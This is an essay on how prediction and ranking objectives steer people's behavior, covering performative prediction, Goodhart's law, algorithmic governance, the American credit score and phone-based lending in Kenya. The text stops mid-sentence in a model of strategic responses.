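# When Optimizing a Commercial Objective Governs How Users Behave

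## How a prediction or ranking objective changes what people do

Software that predicts what people will do often changes what they do. A video service, for example, estimates how long a viewer would watch each of thousands of videos and puts the most promising ones at the top of the screen. Viewers tend to pick from the top, so the estimate helps cause the viewing it predicted. A traffic app can have the opposite effect. When it reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to that road and it fills up. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the mathematics of such feedback, gives both cases as everyday examples. When a loan, an insurance premium or a creator's income depends on the output, people have more reason to study the system and adapt to it.

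The objective is the quantity that a company builds its system to predict or maximize, such as repayment, claims cost or watch time. It is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the company or the user cares about. The video service cares about revenue and the viewer cares about a pleasant evening, but the engineers optimize minutes and clicks because those are what the logs record. Steering means changing what people do rather than predicting it better. Normative power is the ability to set standards of conduct that people follow because something they need depends on doing so. A service that draws a viewer toward longer videos steers her, but it sets her few standards because she needs little from it. It may hold a good deal of normative power over someone who makes videos for a living.

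### Three routes from objective to conduct

People often learn a rule and respond to it, which computer scientists study as strategic classification. A company announces a test, and each person weighs the value of passing against the effort of changing whatever the test measures. Someone for whom passing is worth 10 units of effort will put in as much as she needs to pass, up to 10, and nothing if passing would take more. Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, expect whole populations to behave this way once benefits, opportunities or even social recognition depend on a score. They were examining a 2013 proposal by the publisher Tim O'Reilly, who thought that passenger ratings in ride-hailing apps already regulate drivers better than inspectors and rulebooks do.

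People respond to the rule they believe is in use, which may differ from the actual rule. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) models institutions that exploit this difference by disclosing one decision system and using another, so that people adapt their behavior to the disclosed system while the hidden one determines their outcomes.

A company can also change what people do by changing what it shows them, even if they don't know that a rule exists. In the simplest case, a viewer follows recommendations. A platform can also influence people by changing what they believe about each other. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) models users who act partly on their own leanings and partly on what they expect others to do, which they infer from the posts in their feeds. The platform knows every user's leanings and chooses who sees whose posts. Collective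 action rises if the platform reveals more about the users most inclined to act, and falls if it reveals more about those least inclined. The total depends on the mix of posts in circulation, regardless of which users receive them, so a platform with a target for the total needs to control only that mix. This is a theoretical result about what a platform could do, and it doesn't establish how much any platform does.

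Finally, an objective can change behavior by rewarding what people produce. Creators on a video service may adjust the length, type or description of their videos to rank higher. The company might reward channels for consistency, simply because a consistent channel has a more predictable audience. The supply of videos then changes for all viewers, including those who have never heard of the reward. These creators are also learning a rule, so their case is not clearly separate from strategic classification. The two are worth distinguishing because a borrower who adapts to a score mostly changes her own affairs, while a creator who adapts to a ranking changes what other people see. Viewers may contribute to the system too. Cristianini and Scantamburlo note that YouTube's users generate high-quality information about videos merely by using the service, and need not know that they are part of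 any mechanism.

### Goodhart's law

This adaptation can make the company's original proxy less accurate. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the idea to the economist Charles Goodhart, who described in 1975 how monetary measures broke down after central banks adopted them as targets. In 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

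The harm from optimizing a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model, $M = G + \xi$, in which the measure $M$ equals the true goal $G$ plus a discrepancy $\xi$. For example, a service might rank videos by minutes watched, which reflect interest plus accidents, such as a video left playing in an empty room. If the accidents follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, huge ones are so rare that the top of the ranking still holds interesting videos, and Goodhart's law is weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the top of the ranking fills with videos left playing in empty rooms. Among the highest scores, a higher $M$ then goes with a lower $G$, and maximizing the measure harms the goal.

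Nobody in that model reacts to anything. Selection alone does the harm. When people do react, some of them will inflate $\xi$ on purpose, which is gaming: changing a measured behavior without changing the outcome it was meant to predict. (How to tell gaming from real improvement is a question for the section on phone-based lending.)

Goodhart's law covers cases in which a company's target fails to serve the company's goals. It is less useful when the company benefits from how people change. People may become easier to predict or more profitable to serve. The measure then stays accurate, or perhaps becomes more accurate, so the company sees no sign of a problem.

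### Learning and steering

In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast with enough authority and reach would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Suppose a candidate would receive 50% of the vote if a forecast announced 40% support, and 60% if it announced 80%, with a straight-line response between those points. A forecast of about 53% would then be correct, partly because it was announced. A forecast's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it did not influence the outcome.

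Machine learning long did without any such idea. Its standard theory assumed that the data come from a fixed source which no model can influence. Performative prediction, a field that Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020, drops the assumption and studies predictions that alter the behavior they predict. Its central formula splits the loss that a company suffers after it releases a model:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

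Here $\phi$ is the current model and $\theta$ is its proposed replacement. $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ is the data people generate under the current model, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the data they will generate once they have responded to the new one. $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D})$ is the average loss of model $\theta$ on data $\mathcal{D}$, such as its average prediction error. $\mathrm{PR}(\theta)$, the performative risk, is the company's actual loss after release.

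Suppose the candidate model misjudges viewing time by 10 minutes on average when engineers test it on last month's viewers. After the company releases it, viewers fall into more regular habits, and the same model misses by 7 minutes. The learning part is 10 and the steering part is 7 − 10 = −3. The formula is a tautology, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say, because the added and subtracted terms cancel. But it shows that a company can lower its loss either by fitting people as they are or by moving them to where the loss is smaller. The steering part can also be positive, as with the traffic app whose drivers spoil its forecast.

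A company can steer its users without anyone intending it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, count a company as optimizing over people's reactions when it chooses its model by randomized experiment. This includes the ordinary A/B test, in which a company gives two versions to two random groups and keeps whichever scores better. Engineers who run such a test can't tell from the score alone how much of the gain came from knowing users better and how much from changing them. The same distinction applies when the objective is revenue or watch time instead of accuracy.

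Retraining the model on fresh data, the usual remedy for an outdated model, doesn't help much either. If people respond mildly enough to changes in the model, and the loss function is suitably well behaved, repeated retraining settles on a "performatively stable" model, one whose use produces data on which no other model has a lower loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken this to an echo chamber. Some other model might have led to different behavior and a lower loss, but the company's data don't show how people would have behaved under it.

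### How much a company could move people

Performative power puts a size on all this. It is the largest average change in people's behavior that a firm could cause by changing its system:

$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[ d(z_i, z_i^{f}) \big]$$

The company has $n$ users, numbered from $i = 1$ to $n$. $F$ is the set of changes the company could make, and $f$ is one of them. $z_i$ is what user $i$ does now, $z_i^{f}$ is what she would do if the company made change $f$, and $d$ is the investigator's chosen measure of the gap between them. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, and $\sup$ (supremum) takes the largest result over all possible changes (strictly, the least upper bound).

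Suppose a ranking change alters the time that 100 users spend watching a service each day, by 20 minutes for 30 of them and by 2 minutes for the other 70. The average size of the change is (30 × 20 + 70 × 2) / 100 = 7.4 minutes per user, regardless of who watches more and who watches less. If the 30 watch more and the 70 watch less, average viewing rises by only (600 − 140) / 100 = 4.6 minutes, so anyone who looked at total viewing would underestimate how much the company had changed people's behavior.

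The 7.4 figure is a lower bound on the company's performative power because it measures the effect of one change, while the definition takes the largest effect over every change available. If some other ranking would shift the average user by 15 minutes, performative power is at least 15, and the experiment would not reveal it. A large measured effect is therefore good evidence of power, provided the measurement is sound, which takes some care in the field. A small effect is only weak evidence that the company lacks power, since it may have tested a modest change.

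A firm's performative power also depends on what the investigator chooses to measure. A firm might have great power over how long people use its platform and almost none over how they vote, or have power over creators but little over viewers. A claim that a company "has high performative power" is incomplete unless it specifies the behavior, the people affected and the changes the firm could make.

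Hardt and colleagues study the source of this power in the strategic-classification model, where people spend effort or money to meet a test. A person will spend at most the surplus that the service offers over her best alternative. If acceptance is worth 10 to her and the alternative is worth 7, she will spend up to 3. The company's power cannot exceed a fixed multiple of that surplus, so even a monopolist has none if people can do equally well elsewhere. A monopolist has the most power when people have no alternative.

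Personalization gives a company more power over its users. A single threshold changes the behavior only of people below it who can reach it, because those already above it have no need to change and those far below give up. A company that can set a separate rule for each person can push all of them to change as much as they are willing to.

The same model shows that the burden of adapting falls on applicants. Suppose applicants sit on a single scale, each point of improvement takes one unit of effort, passing is worth 10 units of effort, and improvement on the scale does not make anyone a better risk. On people's original scores, the company's best cutoff would be 50. If it expects them to adapt, its best cutoff is 60. Everyone who started at 50 or above then passes, climbing to 60 if necessary, so the company accepts exactly the applicants it wanted to begin with. An applicant who started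 at 50 uses 10 units of effort to gain something worth 10, which leaves her no better off than if the company had refused her.

In the model, competition between two companies is enough to reduce the power of each to zero. This mirrors Joseph Bertrand's classic result, in which two sellers of identical goods compete away all their profit. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions that the two services are perfect substitutes, that every user goes to whichever treats her better, and that neither company will adopt a rule that loses it money. A person whose contacts are all on one network doesn't have two interchangeable services to choose from.

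Each company can also have zero power while a shared standard binds everyone. In the model's equilibrium, both companies use the same cutoff and applicants still work to meet it, but neither company can profitably lower the cutoff, and either would lose its users by raising it. Elsewhere in the paper, firms that collude recover the power of a monopolist. This seems important for any market in which many firms rely on one shared score.

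None of these results shows that power is bad for people. Hardt and colleagues treat harm as a separate matter that needs its own argument, and they are surely right. For example, an insurer that gets its customers to drive more slowly has exercised power over them, but the customers may be glad of it.

### When steering amounts to governance

To decide whether anyone governs people, we need a definition of governing, not just a measure of how far people move. The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) defines power as, roughly, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. It defines governing as settling on, implementing and, if necessary, enforcing the norms that constitute an institution or community. Governing in this sense doesn't require intent, and Lazar writes that the systems that mediate between people will do these things "whether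 intentionally or otherwise."

Steering deserves the name of governance, in the sense that matters here, when four conditions hold together:

- The rule governs access to something people need, such as credit, insurance or the audience they live off. Otherwise they can shrug it off.
- Leaving is costly. This is the surplus over the outside option, seen from the user's side.
- The rule reaches enough people, for long enough, that common habits form around it.
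- Nobody whom those people have authorized set the standard.

Need, difficulty of leaving and scale make a company's rule resemble a speed limit set by a parliament. The last condition, the lack of a mandate, makes the resemblance troubling, because a parliament has a mandate to govern. The other conditions are matters of degree, so there will be borderline cases. Philosophers who write about domination face the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that domination comes in degrees and that someone can suffer it even if nobody has total power over her.

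Lazar's larger contribution is to explain how software can govern without looking much like law. He distinguishes extrinsic power, which acts on people from outside, from intermediary power, which works from inside their relationships. A law, for example, is extrinsic because it sets limits and penalties that people can still choose to disobey. The operator of a network that connects creators with audiences has intermediary power. It determines what each can do to reach the other, and users can't disobey by taking an option that the network doesn't offer.

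Brokers and matchmakers have always adapted their methods to the people in front of them, but only for a few relationships at a time. Law, language and custom shape everyone's relationships, but no one can change them quickly. Lazar is struck by how algorithmic intermediaries combine this wide reach with a broker's adaptability. A few executives can alter the terms on which billions of people deal with each other, and the system can fit those terms to each person.

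This account suits a social media feed better than a credit score. Lazar limits it to systems through which people communicate and interact, and he explicitly excludes tools that only inform someone's decision, such as the models that judges consult about bail. An insurer that monitors braking doesn't mediate between the driver and other people. Its power over her is mostly extrinsic, because she can still brake hard if she pays a higher premium. Lazar's definition of governing still covers this case because it concerns who determines and enforces norms, by whatever means.

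Lazar thinks a better objective would not solve the problem. He judges any governing power by what someone uses it for, how they use it, and what right they have to it. In his view, Facebook's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, does well on the first two, since its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But the company created the board unilaterally, so the board lacks the authority to govern, which has to come from the people subject to the power. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI, separating alignment, which concerns whether a system optimizes for the right objectives, from legitimacy, which concerns what right someone has to set those objectives and whether the people living under them accept that right. On either view, a company could replace engagement with some measure of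 users' well-being and still not have shown that it has the authority to govern them.

In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, a reply to Lazar's lectures, the philosopher Jørgensen (2023) thinks he should start with the governed and ask what options they must have to avoid oppression. She thinks that looking first for the agent who governs misses cases where norms are established and enforced although no specific agent holds the power. She also doubts that software is special in silently foreclosing options, since law does this too. American women, for example, could not get credit cards in their own names until 1974.

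Lazar thinks his subject has an advantage because an algorithmic intermediary, unlike a social structure, is a discrete actor, so responsibility is easier to assign. That seems right for a single company's feed, but less so for a standard that emerges from many lenders, landlords and scoring firms, each of which could truthfully say that it only reads the score. Jørgensen's starting point looks more useful in that case.

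Incentives involve power, the political scientist Ruth Grant argues in her 2011 book *Strings Attached*. According to the Times Higher Education review, she sees them as more than trades because people use them, like coercion and persuasion, to get others to do what they want. An economist might still find talk of governing overblown, since every price steers people and an incentive is a voluntary trade that either side can decline. A Cato Institute review of the book gives the example of a shop that gets its customers to buy more by offering free shipping above a certain sum. Nobody would say the shop governs them.

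By this argument, a shop's offer of free shipping is also an exercise of power, though a trivial one. An economist may object that the argument therefore proves too much. But Grant's answer only counts incentives among the forms of power, without showing that they govern anyone. Whether they do depends on the four conditions, and the shop fails most of them, since its customers can buy elsewhere in a minute and little they need depends on the offer. The objection is most persuasive in competitive markets, where the model of Hardt and colleagues also finds no performative power, and it weakens as the alternatives get worse.

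An ordinary price is for the thing on sale, but a score can also make that price depend on the buyer's conduct in another part of life. The cost of a loan, for example, can depend on how the borrower has handled other debts. Some ordinary prices still meet the conditions about need, exit and scale, such as the price of water in a town with a single private supplier. Public regulators commonly influence such prices.

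## The American credit score as a set of rules for household finance

A FICO score is a number between 300 and 850 that ranks Americans by how likely they are to fall badly behind on a debt (roughly, 90 days late on an account) within the next two years. Higher scores mean lower risk. The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO) builds the formula by searching old credit records for factors that correlated with default. FICO says nearly all American lenders use its scores.

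Fair Isaac's statisticians only had to predict default, which didn't require a view on how a household should run its finances. But a family's mortgage, car loan and credit cards may depend on a credit score, so habits that correlated with repayment in the past are now worth adopting for the sake of the score.

The data come from three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, to which lenders report their customers' accounts. Fair Isaac keeps the formula secret but publishes approximate weights:

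| Category | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% | Payments made on time or late, bankruptcies, debts in collection |
| Amounts owed | 30% | Debts, accounts with balances, share of available credit in use |
| Length of credit history | 15% | How long the person has had credit |
| New credit | 10% | Recent applications and newly opened accounts |
| Credit mix | 10% | Cards, store accounts, installment loans, mortgages |

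A borrower owes $1,500 on one credit card and nothing on a second, and each card has a $3,000 limit. Her utilization, the share of her available credit that she is using, is 1,500 / 6,000 = 25%, and it counts under amounts owed. She decides she doesn't need the second card and closes it. Her debt and income haven't changed, but her utilization is now 1,500 / 3,000 = 50%, which tends to lower her score. She could get back to 25% by repaying $750, or by persuading her bank to double the limit on the remaining card, which would also make it easier for her to get deeper into debt.

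The ratio on each card matters too. For the best scores, Experian's *What's the Most Important Factor of Your Credit Score?* recommends using less than 10% of the limit on every card, or less than $300 in this case. If our borrower had kept the second card and moved half her debt onto it, she would have gone from 50% on one card to 25% on each without repaying any of it.

Counting utilization is sensible because people who use most of their available credit may be short of money, as Experian points out, and an unused card is some protection in an emergency. But the statistical link between utilization and credit risk comes from people who mostly weren't arranging their cards to suit a formula, and someone who moves balances around to improve the ratio is gaming it.

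### Steady borrowing, on the record

The ideal customer under these weights borrows a little from several kinds of lender, keeps her oldest accounts open, and never pays late. Being in debt, or having been recently, helps. The sociologist Kiviat (2019), in *Credit Scoring in the United States*, cites an estimate that 26 million Americans had no file at the major bureaus and another 19 million had files too thin or too old to score. Some had never borrowed, while others had borrowed from relatives or from small banks that don't report to the bureaus, or had paid off their debts long ago.

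Income and savings don't enter the score either. Lenders used to ask about income and occupation on application forms, and many early scoring systems gave points for them. In Kiviat's account, the switch to scores based only on bureau data encouraged the idea that a score reflects how people behave rather than their position in society. But paying on time is harder for someone with irregular work and no wealthy relatives to call on in an emergency. In 2007, 52% of Black Americans and 30% of Hispanic Americans had scores in the lowest fifth of the distribution, compared with 16% of white Americans.

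Since the mid-2000s, lenders, regulators and scoring companies have tried to bring more people into the credit system by adding rent, phone and utility payments to their files. Kiviat is skeptical, arguing that a low score tends to attract the sort of loan that gets people into trouble, and that the campaign leaves little room for people who don't want credit companies watching them at all.

### How a refusal becomes advice

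American law requires a lender who turns someone down because of her credit file to give the main reasons. When the lender uses a credit score, the reasons are short standard phrases called reason codes, such as "Proportion of loan balances to loan amounts is too high." A code only identifies a factor that lowered the applicant's score, but an applicant who wants the loan will naturally read this one as an instruction to pay down her debts. Other codes are harder to act on, such as "Length of time accounts have been established," where she can do little except wait and keep her oldest card open.

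Fair Isaac did not want borrowers to learn these rules. When Congress held a hearing on the matter in 2000, the company worried that people who understood the score would game it and make it less predictive. But members of both parties thought people should see their scores so that they could raise them. California passed a disclosure law, and by 2003 Congress had given all Americans the right to see their scores, for a fee. Fair Isaac later ran advertisements during the national football championship reminding people to check their scores on its website. By 2019, selling people their own scores and reports was a billion-dollar business, so the industry was earning money from borrowers adapting to the score, as Fair Isaac had feared they would.

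People seem to follow the advice. Kiviat describes research on borrowers who believed they were more creditworthy than their scores suggested, for reasons the official data didn't capture. They worked harder at whatever might raise their scores instead of rejecting the system.

Lenders don't always want the behavior that raises a credit score, though. Since the mid-1990s, they have increasingly used separate scores to predict how profitable a customer will be. One credit-scoring textbook that Kiviat quotes describes the ideal customer as someone who carries a high balance, misses the odd payment but doesn't default, and "probably has a low bureau score." A borrower who always pays in full is a safe risk but may bring in little revenue. This is evidence against any simple claim that lenders designed the FICO score to produce the customers they wanted.

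### What happened when borrowers saw their scores

The best evidence on how people respond comes from a field experiment with Sallie Mae, a large American student-loan company. In June 2015, the company began showing customers their FICO scores and two reason codes on its website. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, followed 406,994 of its borrowers for the next two years. All of them could log in to see this page, and about 90%, chosen at random, also received a quarterly email with a link to it. The emails didn't contain the score.

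After one year, 17.5% of the borrowers who were not sent the emails had been at least 30 days late on some account in the previous six months. The emails reduced this figure by 0.7 percentage points, or about 4%. They also raised the average FICO score by two-thirds of a point and the share of borrowers with scores of at least 620, a common boundary for subprime lending, by 0.4 percentage points.

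These effects are small, but so was the push. More than half of the recipients never opened an email in the first year, and the emails raised the share of borrowers who looked at their scores by only 8.1 percentage points. If the emails worked solely by getting people to look, we can divide the effect on everyone by the share whom the emails persuaded:

$$\frac{0.73 \text{ percentage points}}{0.081} \approx 9.0 \text{ percentage points}$$

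Looking at the score would then have cut late payment by about half among people who looked because of the emails. The same method gives an 8.2-point rise in their scores.

An email from a lender may also remind people to pay their bills. Homonoff and colleagues tested for this. One group stopped receiving emails after three quarters, and a year later its late payments did not differ significantly from those of people who were still getting them. Adding a paragraph about the consequences of a low score, or about what other borrowers were doing, made no detectable difference. Repeated reminders and the extra text are therefore unlikely explanations. But the first emails might still have prompted some people to pay, or to set up automatic payments, without looking at their score, so the 9-point estimate may be too high.

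The tenth of borrowers who started with scores between 600 and 638 accounted for nearly half of the overall reduction in late payments. Their late payments fell by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.4 for everyone else. The worst-off tenth showed no such improvement, perhaps because many of them were already 90 days behind. By the end of two years, the effect on late payments was no longer statistically significant, but the effect on scores had mostly lasted.

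In a survey that fewer than 1% of the borrowers completed, those who had received emails were less likely to overestimate their scores. They were no better at identifying good credit habits, but over 90% of respondents already knew nearly all of those, so respondents seem to have known the rules but misjudged their own scores.

The experiment also produced little sign of borrowers gaming the score. Card utilization, the easiest thing to manipulate, did not change significantly. Late payments fell significantly, and paying on time is close to the outcome the score is meant to predict. Paying on time was probably good for the borrowers too, since Americans were paying more than $11 billion a year in late fees.

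Their gain from the score itself was modest. Homonoff and colleagues cite research in which, for people with scores between 600 and 700, a 10-point rise was associated with an interest rate about a third of a percentage point lower on a new card. By that estimate, an 8.2-point rise would save someone with a $1,500 balance about $4 a year. The benefit can be much larger when a few points move a borrower above a lender's cutoff.

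The researchers had only these borrowers' credit bureau records, so they couldn't tell whether some had paid their cards on time by emptying their savings. The borrowers were also young, with an average age of 25. Most importantly, all of them were already subject to FICO scoring, including those who received no emails. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a lender drawing attention to a score, which is a much smaller change than introducing one. Measuring how far scoring has altered American borrowing would require a comparison group whose loans didn't depend on a score, and such people are hard to find.

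### Insurance, rent and work

Credit bureaus have sold their files to insurers and employers for more than a century, and Congress made these uses explicitly lawful in 1970. Businesses outside lending have since begun using credit scores too. According to Kiviat, car insurers use them to predict claims, landlords to predict who will pay the rent, and hospitals to decide which debts to pursue. Employers look at credit reports when they hire. In 2011 Fair Isaac launched a score that used facts such as car ownership to predict whether patients would take their medicine.

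A person who falls behind on a loan may pay more for car insurance, put down a larger deposit on an apartment and face a more suspicious employer. Each of these setbacks makes the next bill harder to pay. The sociologist Akos Rona-Tas, whom Kiviat cites, calls applying credit data outside lending "off-label use" and considers it especially harmful because the bureaus' data contain so many errors and omissions.

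It also makes the score much harder to ignore. Someone who dislikes debt could once have avoided the system by not borrowing, with some inconvenience. She can't so easily do without a home, a job or, in much of the United States, a car. The spread of scores beyond lending therefore strengthens two of the conditions for governance set out earlier, the need for a good score and the difficulty of leaving, even if Fair Isaac never changes a weight.

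Insurance is the least intuitive of these uses, because a late card payment has no obvious connection to car crashes. Insurers argued that the scores predict claims and that it is fair to charge people according to what predicts their claims. Kiviat's *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019) examines how American policymakers responded. According to a summary on the sociology site The Society Pages, they objected when the results clashed with their own ideas of good and bad behavior, not because the scores were mysterious. Some wanted exemptions for "extraordinary life circumstances," so that an insurer could not penalize a customer whose credit had suffered after the death of a spouse or child.

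Exempting a widow from higher prices because her bad credit isn't her fault is humane, but it seems to imply that other people with bad credit should pay more because theirs is. The insurers' statistics don't support this distinction, since they show that low scores go with more claims whatever the reason for the low score. By exempting only people who weren't at fault, policymakers treated a correlation as a judgment on conduct and left it in force for everyone else. Kiviat reports that companies have avoided major regulation of these uses by arguing that the scores predict behavior that companies have good reason to predict.

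Ordinary Americans also don't seem to accept that data is fair to use just because it is predictive. For *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat surveyed a nationally representative sample about information that car insurers and lenders might use, from credit scores to browser histories. People drew strong moral distinctions between types of data even when told that the data predicted claims or defaults.

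In *Classification situations*, sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy argue that markets increasingly sort individuals by statistical risk into positions that shape their chances in life, much as class does. This sorting sets the price of a loan. It also carries a moral judgment, because a person's position appears to follow from her own past choices, so a high score looks like a reward for prudence and a low one like a failure of character. The unequal circumstances behind those choices, in a phrase of theirs that Kiviat quotes, "magically disappear from view."

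This is more an interpretation than a measured effect, and borrowers who thought their scores were too low hadn't entirely accepted them. But the argument over insurance fits it well, because even critics of the scores ended up asking who deserved a bad one.

### Compared with the loan officer

Complaints that credit scores moralize should be weighed against the practices that scores replaced. In the nineteenth century, credit bureaus sent agents to ask about people's drinking and gambling. Later, credit managers in department stores interviewed applicants and noted their manners and dress. Some lenders required a married woman to get her husband's permission to borrow. Early point systems were no better in this respect. One in use around 1970 gave an applicant 7 points for being white, 4 for being Hispanic and none for being Black.

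Congress outlawed the use of sex, marital status and race in lending in the mid-1970s, and regulators treated statistical scoring as a way to make decisions consistently and without personal prejudice. Scoring was also quick. In the early 1970s, Bank of America took about a week to decide on a credit card application. Between 1970 and 1998, the share of households with a general-purpose credit card rose from 16% to 68%. Scoring was one cause of this, along with the deregulation of interest rates, but Kiviat thinks it is hard to say how much scoring increased lending overall. Lenders could still use facts that correlate with race, such as postal codes. Even so, Fourcade and Healy describe the American credit market as a leveling force as well as a source of new divisions.

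For most applicants, a rule that they can discover and satisfy is surely better than a stranger's impression of their character. The trouble is that this advantage can't be separated from the power that goes with it. People can't adapt much to a loan officer's hunches, which differ from one bank to the next. They can adapt to a published list of five categories, and a whole country can do so at once. (Some discretion survives, to be fair. Kiviat cites a study of lenders who looked for the story behind a low score and forgave more if the applicant was polite and punctual.)

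The other defense is that the habits are good for people. This is convincing for paying on time, where the Sallie Mae experiment supports it, but less convincing for keeping an unwanted card open or borrowing just to have a record. A useful test is whether the habit would still help the borrower if nobody were scoring her. Paying on time would still save her late fees, but keeping the unwanted card would do little except tempt her to spend.

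### New scores and new loans

The government had a large part in making the score a standard for mortgages. Freddie Mac and the larger Fannie Mae are government-backed companies that buy home loans from lenders, so lenders tend to make loans that the two will buy. In 1995 Freddie Mac, wanting more consistent and fairer decisions, wrote to lenders that it would classify loans partly by FICO score, with 660 as the line between prime and subprime. The letter surprised Fair Isaac, which hadn't planned for the prediction tool it made to become a national threshold almost overnight.

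The version in use since then, Classic FICO, now has a competitor. On September 4, 2026, the agency that regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac opened their business to VantageScore 4.0, which the three credit bureaus created together. The agency's director, Bill Pulte, accused FICO of being a monopoly that had raised its prices by 1,800% since 2020. *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that 37% of that month's conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting software included a VantageScore. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) reports that FICO 10T, a newer score from Fair Isaac, is due to reach all lenders who sell to the two companies in September 2028. The regulator also plans to retire Classic FICO, tentatively in 2028, according to *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation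 and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026).

The two new scores change what borrowers have to do because both use trended data, which track how a person's balances move over time. When a score uses only a single snapshot, someone who clears her cards shortly before applying for a mortgage can look like someone who always clears them. With trended data, her earlier balances count too, so a last-minute payment should help her less. That makes the scores harder to game, and a borrower who wants a good rate has to keep to the standard for longer.

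The formulas can give the same person very different scores. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, a gap he thought would save them thousands of dollars. Another mortgage professional told Once that people with long credit records, like herself, tend to score lower on VantageScore than on Classic FICO.

Two rival scores may still leave borrowers with one shared standard to meet, as in the model of Hardt and colleagues. Lenders, not borrowers, choose the score, and both companies start from the same bureau files. Competition might make scores cheaper, and lenders may favor whichever one qualifies more of their applicants, but nobody has much reason to drop the basic requirement of a long, visible record of borrowing and repaying on time. A public agency decides which scores count for these mortgages,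 but it chooses between finished formulas, and no legislature decided that closing a spare credit card should count against someone.

A good deal of borrowing has grown up outside credit files. Under buy now, pay later plans, a shopper splits a purchase into a few installments at the checkout. Americans spent more than $160 billion this way in 2025, according to research by Federal Reserve economists described in Broderick's *Americans spent more than $160 billion last year* (2026). Potts's *When Buy Now, Pay Later Can Mean You’re Paying a Whole Lot* (2026) reports that more and more of them use the plans to make ends meet, not just for large one-time purchases. For years these loans didn't affect credit scores. In June 2025 FICO announced versions of its score that take them into account, but a loan can only count if it appears in the borrower's file. In June 2026, whether it did still depended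 on the provider, the type of plan and sometimes the bureau, according to Credit Plainly's consumer guide *Buy Now, Pay Later Credit Reporting* (2026).

For now, two shoppers with identical habits may build different records because they chose different payment options at checkout. Fuller reporting would let careful users build a history. It could also hurt them, since someone who splits ten purchases opens ten loans, and a formula that treats each one as an ordinary new account might give a routine shopper the score of someone in financial trouble. Affirm, one of the largest providers, has begun to rely less on the traditional score. Its new underwriting model approves some people who have no FICO score, according to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026).

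## Phone-based lending in Kenya and what borrowers change to qualify

Lenders in Kenya often have no useful credit file, so they judge applicants by how they use their phones. The loans are small, sometimes only a few dollars, and many arrive through mobile money, an account held with a phone company. The dominant service is M-Pesa, which the phone company Safaricom launched in 2007. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) cites a World Bank report finding that 32% of Kenyan adults borrow from mobile-money providers and 25% borrow only from them. People borrow for needs such as school fees and everyday spending. Interest can exceed 100% a year, and default rates have reached 40%.

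### From text messages to a credit limit

Safaricom has the best records. In 2012, it and a Kenyan bank launched M-Shwari, which offered loans of about $1 to $500 and scored customers partly on their calls and airtime purchases. Competitors can't see Safaricom's records, but customers get a text message for every M-Pesa transaction. With a customer's permission, a lender's app can collect those messages and reconstruct most of the customer's M-Pesa statement.

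Someone then has to classify the messages. One team that Mwesigwa and colleagues met had labeled 50,000 texts for a Silicon Valley startup and added categories for food and sports betting to the startup's list. Data scientists turn the labeled messages into variables, such as income last month and the month before, check which ones correlate with repayment, and usually keep fewer than 20. A new lender has no repayment records, so it may start with points that experienced loan officers assign by judgment. A consultant who had built such systems called this "guesswork, but expert guesswork."

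Lenders can badly misjudge who will repay. A startup the researchers call Moonshot at first assumed that anyone with 1.5 million shillings (about $12,000) passing through her accounts would surely repay a loan of 500 shillings, but the repayment rate was around 20%. Many of these customers were borrowing from five or six lenders at once, and small penalties didn't bother them.

Lenders often set a credit limit instead of just accepting or refusing an applicant. The limit may start below $1 and rise as the borrower builds a record. Moonshot might judge that two people can each afford 20,000 shillings but give one a lower starting limit because of something in her past, then raise it if her behavior "gets better." A sliding limit gives nearly all borrowers a reason to keep adapting, since there is usually a higher limit to aim for, whereas a single pass mark would affect only some of them.

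*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people named qualifying for larger digital loans as one of their top five reasons for saving in mobile-money accounts. It also cites a 2015 Bloomberg story about a swindler who spent months working out a lender's rules with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

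### How far a reward moves behavior

Björkegren and colleagues wanted to predict such responses before a lender puts a rule into use. They start from a simple model of strategic classification in which people know the rule. Suppose a customer would normally make $x_0$ calls a week, and each call is now worth $b$ to her because it raises her limit. Every extra call is a little more trouble than the one before, so her total effort grows with the square of the change. She chooses the number of calls $x$ that maximizes

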